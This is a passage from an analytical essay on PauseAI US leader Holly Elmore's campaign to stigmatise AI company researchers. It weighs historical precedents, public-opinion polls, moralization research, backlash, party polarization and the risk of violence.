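Campaigners eventually targeted the companies as well. In 1990 California's health department ran a television advertisement in which actors playing tobacco executives discussed how to replace the customers who had quit or died. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The manufacturers stayed in business, and more than a billion people worldwide still use tobacco.

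With cigarettes, the big change was in the number of customers, each of whom could cut demand a little by quitting. Elmore wants companies to stop developing new models, and she doesn't ask the public to give up existing ones. If stigma did for AI what it did for cigarettes, many Americans would stop using chatbots over the next fifty years, but the companies would carry on developing new models.

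### Landmines

The campaign against landmines is a better model because it ended in a treaty, and in this case the stigma did come before the law. Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, when mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month by the Red Cross's estimate. Only five years later, in December 1997, 122 governments signed a ban in Ottawa, and it came into force in March 1999.

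Campaigners also pressed manufacturers. Human Rights Watch contacted 47 American companies that had been involved in making mines or their parts, and reported in 1997 that 17 had agreed to give up this work. It asked the companies for promises and did not single out their engineers.

About 160 countries now belong to the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave. Most armies could give up landmines fairly easily, but these five countries changed their minds once they felt they needed them. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most of the work happens.

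The table compares these cases with what Elmore is proposing.

| Campaign | Main target | Harm | Stigma or law first | Could the activity move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American slavery | A practice and the people who profited from it | Visible | Stigma | Yes, owners could sell people into other states |
| Tobacco | A product, and later its makers | Measured, but delayed for each smoker | Both grew together | Yes, companies could sell abroad |
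| Landmines | A weapon, governments and manufacturers | Visible | Stigma | Yes, to countries outside the treaty |
| Frontier AI | Companies and their employees | Mostly predicted | Stigma, if Elmore succeeds | Yes, without a global treaty |

The biggest difference is that the worst harm from AI hasn't happened. Landmine campaigners could introduce a politician to someone who had lost a leg. Human cloning, which Miller mentions only in passing, is a more helpful precedent on this point because many countries banned it before anyone had cloned a person. But few people had any use for human cloning, and no company was making billions from it.

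### Recruits and researchers

People seem to want more money for disreputable work. In the 1990s the economist Robert Frank asked graduating Cornell students whether they would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society or for Camel cigarettes at the same salary. Nearly nine in ten preferred the charity, and the median student in that group wanted about $15,000 more a year to switch. The students were only answering a hypothetical question, but Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski later found that executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling earned more than comparable executives elsewhere.

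This helps Elmore's claim about admiration and pay, but it also shows that stigmatized companies can fill their top jobs by paying extra.

During the Vietnam War, students put more direct pressure on recruitment by protesting against campus recruiters from Dow Chemical, which made napalm for the US military. Dow stopped making napalm in 1969, after another company won the contract. The military could still buy it, so to end the supply, the protests would have needed to reach every willing supplier.

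One of Miller's critics on the forum argued that campaigns against weapons, fossil fuels and tobacco had targeted companies, chief executives and politicians, and that none had really tried to stigmatize the researchers. The critic thought leaders were easier to blame, and gave the example of Lady Constance Lytton, a British suffragette who described policemen and even prison guards as very good people and blamed those in charge. The critic also feared that attacking researchers would make the movement lose credibility it still needed, and suggested that Miller at least stick to the heads of the AI companies.

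The historical claim is a little too sweeping, given the treatment of vivisectionists. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and other scientists condemned him within days. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. But most of his profession already agreed that what he did was wrong, while AI researchers have no such agreement about building more capable models.

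Miller conceded that a tiny group can hurt itself by calling the majority evil, but said polls show that most people are already worried about AI, and that the problem is that they don't know they are the majority. Even if he is right, this doesn't explain why worried people should blame researchers rather than chief executives. He came closer to explaining this in another exchange, where he said that AI companies pay people enough to ignore their qualms, and that this "makes the evil very individual".

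This point has some merit. A prison guard in Lytton's day might have struggled to find other work, whereas an Anthropic researcher could have another well-paid job within weeks, so the researcher is easier to blame for staying.

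## Whether moral condemnation causes backlash or polarization

An Anthropic researcher may deserve more blame than a prison guard did, but saying so in public could still be a mistake. Elmore's critics warn of backlash, in which condemnation makes its targets or onlookers more hostile to the cause, and of polarization, in which opinion sorts into opposed camps, often along party lines. They also fear that she will drive away her allies and that somebody will get hurt. The evidence for some of these predictions is much better than for others.

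### The moral duel

The forum critic who told Miller to stick to chief executives thought the effect of calling people evil depends on how many others already share the campaigner's view. If a campaigner calls a meat-eater evil, onlookers have to decide whether the meat-eater is a bad person or the campaigner is a bad (or stupid) one. The critic called this a "moral duel" and thought it used up the moral standing of both sides. The critic expected the meat-eater to run out of standing first where 90 percent of people are already vegetarian, and thought disapproval does seem to deter meat-eaters in parts of India. If only 1 percent are vegetarian, the campaigner would run out first and lose the standing a young movement needs to win people over.

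Miller replied to the critic that worried people are already the majority. The critic admitted to being "extremely confused" about how the movement could be both a tiny minority and a majority. The critic had elsewhere cited a survey in which 55 percent of Americans agreed, and 12 percent disagreed, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Elmore makes a similar claim to Miller's. She told Shapira in mid-2026 that 60 to 80 percent of the public is on her side, depending on which part of PauseAI US's platform a poll asks about. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* supports the lower end of that range. It reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,509 American adults, in which 67 percent favoured a temporary pause on AI that could do most things better than people, to last until tougher rules existed. Another 16 percent were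 opposed and the rest were unsure. The question credited the idea to "some experts", which probably raised support, and only a little over half of the supporters felt strongly.

Polls from 2026 mostly measured opinion on the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that in February 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Opinion had changed little by the autumn, when Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow".

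Elmore's 80 percent figure matches public support for milder demands than a pause. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards and 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to an outright ban or leaving the companies alone.

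A majority probably supports a pause that ends when Congress passes better rules. It is much less clear that a majority supports Elmore's pause, which has no end date. She seems to know the support is shallow, since she told Shapira that people are "basically down" but probably don't know many of the details.

These questions were about policy, not about whether the people who build AI are doing wrong. The answers are therefore a poor guide to what onlookers think of the accused, which is what the moral duel depends on. Plenty of voters want higher taxes on the rich and think no worse of a neighbour who earns a lot. A voter could likewise want Congress to slow down Anthropic and still be proud of a niece who works there.

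The effect of condemnation also depends on who the onlookers are. Elmore's callouts mostly reach people who follow AI arguments online, the audience whose disapproval would matter most to a researcher with a job offer. In the survey of EA Forum users that a commenter quoted to her, the two groups closest to her view made up 39 percent of respondents. If the critic's theory is right, she should expect to lose duels in front of this audience, and the low score of her post about abolitionists is consistent with that.

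The critic also worried that by calling people at AI companies evil, the movement attacks experts it relies on to warn the public. People who cannot judge a danger for themselves tend to follow experts, as they followed doctors on cigarettes and climatologists on global warming, and many of the leading experts on AI work for the companies or run them. So far these experts have kept speaking out. Over a thousand employees signed the call for tools to slow AI research in the month after Elmore's June posts on callouts, and Ortutay and Sanders wrote in October that even company leaders were calling for a slowdown. This doesn't prove that callouts are harmless, since most of these people may never have read Elmore, but there is no sign yet of the damage the critic feared.

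### Burned bridges

When Elmore said on the EA Forum that effective altruism had a serious courage problem, several people agreed that it did. One, a technical researcher who works with the AI companies when doing so improves safety, said that the policy professionals they met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. The researcher added that people who hide their opinions on the way to the top will find nobody listening when they get there.

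Others thought she was accusing the wrong people. One reader said she should be disappointed in the minority of EAs who want to speed AI up, since the community as a whole does not. Elmore had granted that EAs outside the Bay Area and Washington might dislike the companies, but said "they aren't the influential ones".

An undecided reader worried that campaigning for an early pause might alienate people who would support a later one, and cited the researcher Carl Shulman. Elmore said Shulman had messaged her to say he meant only that it would be bad for one country or company to pause alone. The reader then quoted Shulman at length. Shulman did think that a pause would do more good later and that asking for one now was a poor use of political capital. But he also said he might see a binding agreement among all the great powers differently. Elmore wants such an agreement, so his view counts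 against her less than the reader supposed, though he hardly supports her.

Elmore answered the concern about burning bridges by saying that EAs "pretend like they're gonna withdraw support that we actually never had". She has a point. By her account, funders had turned down her grant applications because they disliked protests, so she had no funding from them to lose. But she also treated the undecided reader as an opponent, telling them that they were looking for permission to stay on a "corrupt be-the-problem strategy". The reader replied that this was not an effective way to persuade people.

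Yudkowsky is a more serious loss, because he already wants a treaty. Elmore told Shapira that a long conversation with him about the callouts "kinda ended our relationship". When she asked what she had done to make him so angry, he said he was afraid of what she would do if she had power in his movement. He compared her methods to a "woke dynamic" of punishing people who won't help enforce your rules.

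However, Elmore and Yudkowsky were not close allies before the callouts. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now campaigns against building superintelligence. Elmore says MIRI never supported her group, even after PauseAI US held launch events for his book in about four American cities. She also says that when she sent MIRI drafts of open letters, it would reply two months later that it disliked a word. This is only her account, but if it is accurate, the callouts damaged a friendship more than they reduced her institutional support.

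Some people who disagree with Elmore still associate with her. Shapira is still a member of PauseAI US, although he disagrees with many of her attacks. In September 2026, two months after the callouts, Elmore published a conversation with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry. According to her summary, Marcus isn't ready for a pause on AI, which is her main demand, but does want one on OpenAI.

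PauseAI Global, the international group, has stated that PauseAI US has a different leadership and approach. This may simply reflect that they are two legal entities, and not be a criticism of callouts. It gives the global group a way to limit the damage if Elmore offends someone it wants to work with, though a journalist or legislator may not notice the difference between two organisations both called PauseAI.

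### Moral conviction and compromise

People find it harder to bargain over something they see as a matter of right and wrong. The political scientist Timothy Ryan found in 2017 that Americans with moral convictions about a political issue tended to oppose compromise on it and to think less of politicians who compromised.

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and five colleagues looked for this kind of conviction about AI. They first examined 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found levels of moral language about AI comparable to those for vaccines and genetically modified food. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

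Researchers asked representative samples of Americans about uses of AI including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 percent opposed it outright. Most opponents gave answers that psychologists treat as signs of moral conviction. They would still object if the use proved beneficial, they objected to even a small amount of it, and they thought it wrong everywhere. People's answers about the different uses were also correlated, as if they came from a general feeling about AI rather than from weighing each case. Yet opponents usually defended their view with practical arguments.

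Finally, the researchers invited participants from two of the surveys back, after 75 days in one case and 573 in the other, for a task in which using AI would help them. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42 percent less.

Supporters who would object to AI even if it proved beneficial have no reason to let development resume after a pause that is meant to be temporary. They might also reject a treaty that left today's models running. If Elmore builds her movement out of such people, they may not accept her own terms.

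But the researchers measured objections to using AI, and Elmore objects to building more powerful AI. Her charge of recklessness depends on consequences, and she has said what evidence would change her mind. A person could therefore share her view and score low on this kind of conviction, though her complaint that nobody consented is less open to revision. The research also doesn't show that campaigners cause the conviction. The jump in the headlines came in late 2022, several months before Elmore began working on AI.

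The researchers disagree somewhat about what to do. Michael Inzlicht, a co-author and Oldemburgo de Mello's doctoral supervisor, thinks people should moralize as little as possible. In his introduction to her essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), he calls the people who moralize AI a minority, "despite how loud they are". Oldemburgo de Mello grants in the essay that refusing to negotiate over AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is.

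Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but fewer think it is wrong. Elmore would have to turn the worry into a moral judgement. If Inzlicht is right about the minority, the people she converted might be the least willing to settle for a partial victory, such as a law requiring licences for the largest training runs.

### The parties

Elmore titled a 28 June 2026 post "The problem is not that leftists don't 'believe' in AI" and blamed "culture war" in the subtitle. She described a similar problem to Shapira. She thinks liberals who insist AI does nothing and fans who insist otherwise are really arguing about status, each side claiming that its own institutions are real and the other's are not. She said volunteers arrive at PauseAI US with all sorts of concerns, and those who think AI is powerless soon stop saying so.

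In practice, Elmore keeps her condemnation nonpartisan by judging people on whether they help to stop AI. She was pleased that Yudkowsky's book had influenced Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and equally pleased when the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Fable model. She was dismayed that AI safety people took Anthropic's side, and the only complaint she wanted to hear from them was that OpenAI's models should be restricted too.

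That is more even-handed than most political campaigners are, but her targets may not see it that way. In April she called Dean Ball a "traitor" over an interview in which he weighed a "usurpation of power" by the AI community against a government takeover, and sided with the West Coast AI community. She took his use of the word "usurpation" as an admission. Shapira thought Ball might only have meant that private companies do some things better than governments. Many conservatives believe that, and some could take the insult as an attack on their politics.

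Opinion on the danger has not split by party so far. Ortutay and Sanders reported that concern about the speed of AI crosses party lines and that few Americans think either party would handle it better. Two-thirds disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. He has resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

People disagree more about the remedy. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats are now less confident than Republicans that the US government can regulate AI effectively. That may just reflect who is in the White House, in which case it could reverse after the next election. A split over international coordination matters more to Elmore. In a Fox News (2026) survey of 1,002 registered voters in May, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, six in ten Republicans wanted to act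 independently, and independents divided evenly.

A global pause needs a treaty, and the US Senate can approve one only with a two-thirds vote, which in practice means votes from both parties. So the policy could polarize people even if Elmore never insulted anyone. The callouts would make this worse if Republicans came to see them as part of a left-wing campaign. These polls cannot show such an effect, and few respondents are likely to have heard of Elmore.

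### Violence

PauseAI US requires its protests to be non-violent and not disruptive. Elmore broke with the founders of StopAI, a separate group. Police have arrested StopAI members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone formerly associated with StopAI.

On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a man from Texas. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police suspected he might have had help and were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days earlier to request a late checkout. In July, a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing and more details about his mental health emerged in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's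 *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A preliminary hearing decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial, so none of this establishes his guilt or motive.

The attack came three days before PauseAI US's planned demonstration at the Capitol. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who monitors groups that warn of AI catastrophe, quickly blamed PauseAI's rhetoric. There was a thin link. Elmore told Shapira that the suspect had an account on PauseAI Global's public chat server, which is separate from the American group's, but that he had never completed the steps to become a member and had posted nothing violent. Moderators had warned him over a remark along the lines of "this is the end". Elmore has an obvious interest in the matter, but even a closer link would not show that anything the suspect read on the server caused the attack.

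Elmore also argued that if saying AI is dangerous can inspire violence, so can saying that she inspires violence. She had received some frightening comments, and had written to Weiss-Blatt that if someone hurt her because of this false scapegoating, "my blood is on her hands".

That is a fair reply, but if Weiss-Blatt would share responsibility for an attack on Elmore, then Elmore would share responsibility for an attack on someone she had falsely accused. She can answer that her targets really do work for AI companies, but she can't be as confident about her guesses at their motives. The risk also depends on whom she names. Altman was already one of the most famous executives in the world, and nobody needed a callout to find him. A little-known researcher is easier to reach and probably has no guards.

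Shapira saw a faint connection of this kind in Holly's basilisk, her idea of future trials for AI developers. He said Elmore and PauseAI obviously did not want vigilante justice, but he was bothered by the suggestion that people who know they are doing wrong should expect a consequence that might be unexpectedly quick or brutal.

Oldemburgo de Mello has warned that moral conviction about AI can slide towards accepting violence, but she does not conclude that the public should hear less about the danger, or hear it in calmer language. She told a reader in 2026 that she wanted the moralizers to be fully engaged. She argued that the companies have money and lobbyists, while their moral critics have little power and are easy to dismiss when they get their facts wrong. She wants institutions that help serious critics to be heard, and she asks the critics to be accurate.
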